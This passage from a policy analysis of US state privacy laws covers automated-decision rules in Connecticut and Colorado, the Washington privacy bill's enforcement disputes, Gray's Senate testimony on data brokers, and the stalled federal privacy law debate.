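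Connecticut's 2025 amendments created a weaker version of Minnesota's right. People can contest a decision only "if feasible", and the company does not have to tell them how to get a better result. They can have inaccurate data corrected and the decision re-evaluated only if the decision concerned housing. Francis and Kim argue that Minnesota's law gives companies more reason to design systems whose decisions they can explain, because its basic right to an explanation has no feasibility exception.

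In Connecticut, if the landlord rejected an applicant because records wrongly showed a past eviction, the applicant could ask why the software produced a low score, find the mistake and have the application scored again. But a borrower whom a bank rejected because of a similar mistake would have no right to a re-evaluation under this provision.

The amendments also require an "impact assessment" for any profiling used to make a significant decision, even if the company foresees no harm. The assessment must describe the profiling's purpose and benefits, its input data and results, any measures of the system's performance, and how the company monitors it after deployment. Companies need to include only what is "reasonably known by or available to" them. Francis and Kim think it is unclear whether this requires companies to run new tests.

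EFF's objection to secrecy also applies here, since impact assessments are confidential and exempt from public records requests, though the attorney general can still demand them. Foley & Lardner's *Connecticut Dramatically Expands Its Data Privacy Act* reports that most of the amendments took effect on July 1, 2026, and the impact assessment requirement on August 1.

### California's and Colorado's new rules

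Zweifel-Keegan (2026) noted in November, in *A view from DC*, that two more sets of rules are due to start on January 1, 2027. California's privacy agency finalised regulations in 2025 on assessments and automated decisions. The rules on automated decisions apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. They give people a right to opt out, but companies can often offer an appeal after the decision instead. The regulations also apply to employers because California's privacy law covers employees' data.

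In 2024 Colorado enacted a separate statute, the AI Act, to regulate "high-risk" systems used in significant decisions. The state repealed and replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the replacement drops the act's impact assessments and its duty of care, which would have required companies to protect people from discrimination by their systems.

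The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead focuses on notice and review. It applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services, meaning that the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A company must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language.

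People can then ask to correct inaccurate data, though not the score itself, and to have a person reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, enough information to understand the output, and authority to overrule it, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the output. The January 2020 Washington bill also required meaningful human review, but only for significant decisions made with facial recognition.

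The Colorado act covers job applicants and does not have Virginia's threshold of 100,000 residents. It also has no general exemption for credit reports. The table shows how it would change the results in the landlord and employer examples.

| Who does the scoring | Virginia's privacy law | Colorado's 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| A large landlord, from its own records | Opt-out; assessment if a listed harm is foreseeable | Notice beforehand; explanation, correction and human review after a rejection |
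| A credit reporting agency, for the landlord | Neither | Probably the same duties for the landlord |
| An employer, for job applicants | Neither | Notice beforehand; explanation, correction and human review after a rejection |

The act does not include an opt-out or require assessments, but Colorado's privacy law still does both, so a large landlord there will have to follow two overlapping sets of rules. In July 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) asked the state to align the two laws' definitions, clarify what companies must disclose under each, and streamline people's rights, in *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*. FPF named no individual authors for these comments.

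Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules for the new act by January 1, the day it takes effect. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a first draft in August and issued a revised one in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date companies must comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around.

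Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might also delay the act's start, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave the start date as January 1.

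## What did Gray argue about enforcement and a federal law?

In February 2020, Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna argued that Washington State should pass its privacy bill even though only the attorney general could enforce it. The legislature could not agree on who should enforce it, and the bill died. In December 2021, Gray asked Congress for a comprehensive national law, which Congress has not passed.

### The case for passing a flawed bill

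Some Washington state legislators suspected that a flawed privacy law might be worse than none. Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna gave four reasons not to wait.

They first argued that the "Overton window", the range of policies that politicians treat as realistic, had moved so far that a state could now consider a bill giving its residents rights comparable to those of Europeans. Two years earlier, they wrote, people would have thought such a bill impossible.

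They also expected quick results, because Washington had few limits on the use of personal data beyond its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Under the bill's opt-in rule for sensitive data, the attorney general could stop apps from sharing people's locations without consent. The same rule could stop companies such as Clearview AI from using facial recognition to identify people who had never agreed to it.

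Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna warned against copying Europe's approach to lawsuits without considering how the US and European legal systems differ. The GDPR lets individuals sue, but European law did not have large class actions in which lawyers represent many people at once and are paid only if they win. Washington legislators feared that such suits could harm legitimate businesses under a new law covering the whole digital economy, and doubted that even a very large settlement would give each consumer much. Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna accepted that class actions have benefits, and suggested that Washington could strengthen enforcement later or find a compromise.

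Finally, they argued that legislators could improve the law after passing it. California had amended its 2018 act at least eight times within months.

### What a violation could cost

The bill set a penalty of $7,500 per violation. Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna pointed out that this amount, multiplied by the number of consumers affected, could easily exceed the GDPR's cap of 4% of global revenue.

Suppose a company shares the locations of one million Washingtonians without their consent, and each person counts as one violation. The penalty could reach 1,000,000 × $7,500, or $7.5 billion. A GDPR fine could be that large only if the company had global revenue of at least $187.5 billion. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the GDPR cap would be $400 million, and the Washington penalty could exceed it once the company had shared the locations of 53,334 people.

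The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the most a company could owe, and attorneys general usually settle for far less. California's attorney general could enforce the CCPA from July 2020 but did not announce the first penalty until August 2022. The table shows three early settlements under state comprehensive laws. The last column gives the number of consumers each sum would cover at $7,500 per person.

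| Company | State and year | Payment | Consumers covered at $7,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | California, 2022 | $1.2 million | 160 |
| Healthline | California, 2025 | $1.55 million | 207 |
| TicketNetwork | Connecticut, 2025 | $85,000 | 11 |

Healthline's payment was the largest under California's law up to that point. These sums are far below the theoretical maximum, and a large company could treat them as a minor cost, but the settlements also required companies to change their behaviour. Healthline, a health information website, had to stop sharing article titles with advertisers that suggested a reader had a particular diagnosis. Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna were therefore right that an attorney general can change business practices, although it took longer than they suggested.

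Attorneys general have won much more under other laws. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle facial recognition claims brought under the state's biometric privacy and consumer protection laws. Public enforcement can therefore be severe, but that depends on the statute and how much effort the attorney general puts into a case.

### Should individuals be able to sue?

EFF disagreed with Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna's view of the bill and named the Future of Privacy Forum as one of the groups that had overstated its strength. EFF considered the bill weaker than both the CCPA and the GDPR, partly because the CCPA, unlike the bill, also covered data linked to a household or device. EFF also thought the bill's definition of a "sale" would miss most commercial data sharing, because companies often exchange data for services instead of cash.

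EFF's main demand was a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company for breaking the law. It argued that people can already sue over defective products, car accidents and broken contracts without waiting for the attorney general to act. An attorney general with sole power to enforce the law would probably pursue only large patterns of violations.

On this point the bill was not much weaker than California's law, which let individuals sue only over data breaches. EFF had a stronger case on the definitions, while Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna had a stronger one on consent, because California had no general opt-in rule for sensitive data.

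The later history of Clearview AI supports EFF's position. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued the company under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which includes a private right of action. In 2022 Clearview settled the lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling access to its database of faces to most private businesses across the country.

Opponents of private suits feared there would be too many. According to Bryant's *Washington Privacy Act fails for second time*, the privacy lawyer Mike Hintze warned of "gotcha lawsuits" in *The Seattle Times*. Washington has since tried private enforcement on a smaller scale with its My Health My Data Act of 2023, which lets people sue over the misuse of health data that HIPAA does not cover. The first class action came on February 10, 2025, nearly two years after the law passed, according to WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under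 Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025). That was a slow start, but a health data law affects fewer companies than a comprehensive one would.

### The right to cure

A right to cure gives a company time to fix a violation before the state can penalise it. In 2020 EFF mentioned this as an idea industry had proposed elsewhere. By 2021 it was in Washington's bill, which required the attorney general to send a warning letter and wait 30 days before suing.

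*Analysis of Concerns about the Washington Privacy Act, S. 5062* (Grant, 2021) sets out the objections of the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, to the right to cure. The federation argued that the attorney general could already send a warning when that seemed sensible, so the right would only remove the option to sue immediately. It also objected that the bill did not define a cure, and that a company that fixed the problem in time would pay no penalty or compensation and the case would set no precedent for others.

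This makes the calculated penalty much less of a threat. A company that shared a million people's locations could in theory owe $7.5 billion, but it would owe nothing if it stopped within 30 days of the letter and the attorney general accepted this as a cure. Companies would have less reason to comply before receiving a letter.

There is also evidence in favour of the right. In July 2021 California's attorney general reported that 75% of the businesses that had received notices under the CCPA had fixed the problem within 30 days. Most lawsuits take longer. But the figure does not show how many companies were waiting for a notice before they complied, and California's voters had already voted to remove the right. Sephora and TicketNetwork both paid after failing to fix violations that the state had warned them about.

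A temporary right to cure seems a reasonable compromise, because companies need time to learn a new law but not a permanent free warning.

### How the Washington bill ended

Washington's Senate passed the 2020 bill, which only the attorney general could enforce, by 46 votes to 1. The House added a private right of action and passed its version by 56 to 41. In March the chambers failed to reconcile the two versions. The bill's sponsor, Senator Reuven Carlyle, said in a statement that "the impasse remains a question of enforcement," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Washington State Lawmakers Fail to Reach Privacy Deal* (2020).

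The attorney general's office did not want to be the only enforcer. Bryant reports that Andrea Alegrett, an assistant attorney general, told legislators that violations would go unaddressed if people could not enforce their own rights. This complicates the case Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna made, because the office they were relying on thought its own enforcement would not be enough.

The Senate passed a new version in 2021 by 48 to 1. Halpert and Kersul (2021) describe what followed in *The Washington Privacy Act goes 0 for 3*. Kersul worked for TechNet, a technology trade association. House Speaker Laurie Jinkins would not allow a vote without a private right of action. Representative Drew Hansen then proposed letting people sue for a court order to stop a violation and recover their lawyers' fees if they won. The right to cure would have expired in July 2023.

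Carlyle had rejected private suits in earlier years but now urged business groups to consider the compromise. Most of them still objected, while the ACLU and consumer groups insisted on a stronger right to sue. Representative Shelley Kloba, who had introduced a stricter rival bill, explained the advocates' position in *Rep. Shelley Kloba statement on Legislature declining to adopt the inadequate Washington*, arguing that companies would have too little incentive to obey if people could not win damages.

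Washington still has no comprehensive privacy law, as GeekWire's *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* noted in a look back at the bill. A successor bill introduced in January 2025 (BillTrack50, 2025) died in March 2026.

### Did other states improve their laws later?

Legislators have revisited privacy laws after passing them, as Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna predicted. California, Colorado, Connecticut, Kentucky, Montana, Oregon, Texas, Utah and Virginia all amended theirs in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

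Connecticut is the clearest example. It amended its 2022 law in 2023, 2025 and 2026. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) lists Virginia, Maryland, New Hampshire and Delaware as other states with recent amendments. Between them, the five states added restrictions on precise location data, facial recognition, children's data and inferences about sensitive matters. Delaware will also require companies to investigate the third parties that receive personal data from them and to document those investigations.

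States have been much less willing to change who enforces their privacy laws. None of the amendments on Quinlan's list creates a private right of action, and the Future of Privacy Forum still lists attorney general enforcement as a core component of state laws. A state that passes a law without private suits can easily add another category of sensitive data later, but it has less reason to reopen the dispute over private suits that nearly stopped the law from passing.

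It is hard to say whether Washington gained by waiting. Its residents still lack the general rights to see, correct and delete their data that Virginians have had since 2023. But they got a health data law with private enforcement, which most states lack. If the 2020 bill had passed, legislators might have felt less need for that law, or they might have added it anyway, as Connecticut added its own health data rules.

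### Gray's Senate testimony on data brokers

Gray testified about data brokers on December 7, 2021, to a Senate Finance subcommittee chaired by Elizabeth Warren. The leading state definition describes data brokers as companies that collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. California's registry then listed 490 of them, and Vermont's listed 170.

Gray explained that the term "data broker" covers very different businesses. Some brokers help banks detect fraud or confirm a customer's identity. Others sell lists for advertising, publish people's addresses and court records, or estimate credit risk from rent and utility payments. The same data can be harmless or harmful depending on its use. A repair shop might use a list of people interested in motorcycles to send out discounts, while an insurer might use it to infer that they take risks.

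Brokers are hard to regulate through consent because they have no direct relationship with the people whose data they hold. People know that a hotel or social network has their data, and they can complain or close their account, but they usually don't know which brokers have it. Even in California, where people had a right to opt out of sales, they would have had to find the brokers and manage a separate request for each one. At ten minutes per request, contacting all 490 registered brokers would take almost 82 hours.

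Asking for consent in advance often does not work either, because the broker has no contact with the people concerned. Gray concluded that choice "cannot be the sole safeguard". Some uses of data are so harmful that the law should forbid them even with consent. Others, such as research on public health or on discrimination by AI systems, may be valuable enough to allow without consent. For these cases Gray suggested limits on collection, risk assessments, audits, and restrictions on sensitive data and high-risk automated decisions.

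The testimony ended with three recommendations:

1. Congress should pass a baseline comprehensive privacy law covering both data brokers and companies that deal directly with consumers. Until then, it could create a national broker registry or opt-out system, limit police purchases of data, regulate technologies such as facial recognition, and update the Fair Credit Reporting Act.
2. Congress should strengthen the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) with more money and staff, a dedicated Privacy Bureau, and the power to fine companies for unfair and deceptive practices.
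3. Privacy law should not, within reasonable limits, prevent socially beneficial uses of data, such as detecting discrimination, scientific research, and independent studies of large platforms.

The Senate Finance Committee's *Promoting Competition, Growth, and Privacy Protection in the Technology Sector* (2023) records Gray's more detailed answers to questions. Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician, asked whether a broker could infer that someone had HIV from regular visits to a clinic. Gray agreed and called this a major reason for a law that is not limited to one sector. Brokers often attach location records to a phone's identifier instead of a name and call the records anonymous. Gray explained that a person's movements over time are distinctive enough to reveal who they are.

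Cassidy also asked why brokers sometimes "suppress" data instead of deleting it. Gray replied that a broker may need a short record of a person to make sure their data stays deleted. But a suppression list can itself be sensitive. An advertiser might keep a list of households that have lost a pregnancy to avoid sending them ads for baby products.

Gray was most definite about government purchases of data. Senator Ron Wyden had proposed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. Gray called the bill "a very strong model".

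The argument about opt-outs is convincing, and it also exposes a weakness in the Washington model, which relies heavily on people opting out. A universal opt-out signal solves only part of the problem, because it reaches the websites a person visits but not the brokers that already have their data. A single request to all registered brokers would do more, and California adopted that idea in a 2023 law.

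In written testimony, Gray did not say whether a federal law should override state laws or include a private right of action, the two questions Congress most needed to agree on.

### Have state laws pushed Congress to act?

Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna expected state laws to influence the debate over a federal one. They did not go so far as to claim, as supporters of a national law sometimes do, that the more state laws differ, the more businesses will press Congress to replace them. The record since 2021 gives that claim little support.

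The main obstacle to a federal law is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can set a ceiling, which prevents states from going further, or a floor, which lets them keep stronger rules. Suppose a federal law allowed companies to sell sensitive data with consent. A ceiling would end Maryland's ban on such sales, while a floor would keep the ban and still protect people in the 27 states without a comprehensive law. But under a floor, companies would still have to follow different rules in different states.

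Washington's bill had raised the same question at the local level. EFF objected in 2020 that the bill would override a Seattle rule protecting the privacy of broadband users. The 2021 version left that rule in place but blocked newer local ones, which Grant opposed.

Congress came closest to passing a law in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited data collection and preempted state privacy laws, with some exceptions. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Quinlan writes incorrectly that the bill failed to get out of committee. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that some past bills failed because lawmakers from California and other states opposed the preemption of their own laws.

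The American Privacy Rights Act followed in 2024 and also failed. Its sponsors, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, were both from Washington State. Quinlan says it would have preempted state laws very broadly, including even Illinois's biometric law and Washington's own health data law.

In April 2026, House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, the work of a group that the committee's chairman set up in February 2025 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). The bill mainly follows the framework used by most states with comprehensive privacy laws (Hunton, *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill*, 2026). State laws have therefore influenced Congress as Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna predicted, by giving it a text to copy.

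StateScoop (2026) reported that members of a House subcommittee split along party lines in June over the bill, which would preempt almost all state privacy laws. Republicans wanted one standard for businesses, while Democrats wanted to preserve stronger state protections. Kerry (2026) wrote in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round of federal privacy* that the bill deepened the divisions a bipartisan agreement would have to overcome. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan told Quinlan that the chance of passing a comprehensive law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small".

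The number of states with a comprehensive law rose from five at the end of 2022 to twenty-three in 2026, yet the parties moved further apart on a federal law. New state laws give businesses more reason to want a single federal standard, but each strong one also gives that state's members of Congress something to defend. Most state laws are also similar, so a company that complies with one has already done much of the work of complying with the next, which may reduce the pressure for a federal law.

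Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a federal ceiling less likely. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* reported that Democrats have backed a federal floor for privacy. A bipartisan AI bill offers one possible approach. One of its sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed in November that state laws should survive if they are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

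A federal privacy law could use the same test, but someone would have to decide which state laws pass it. Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data clearly protects people more than a consent rule does. Minnesota's right to challenge a profiling decision is harder to compare with a federal right to opt out beforehand, because each helps people the other does not.
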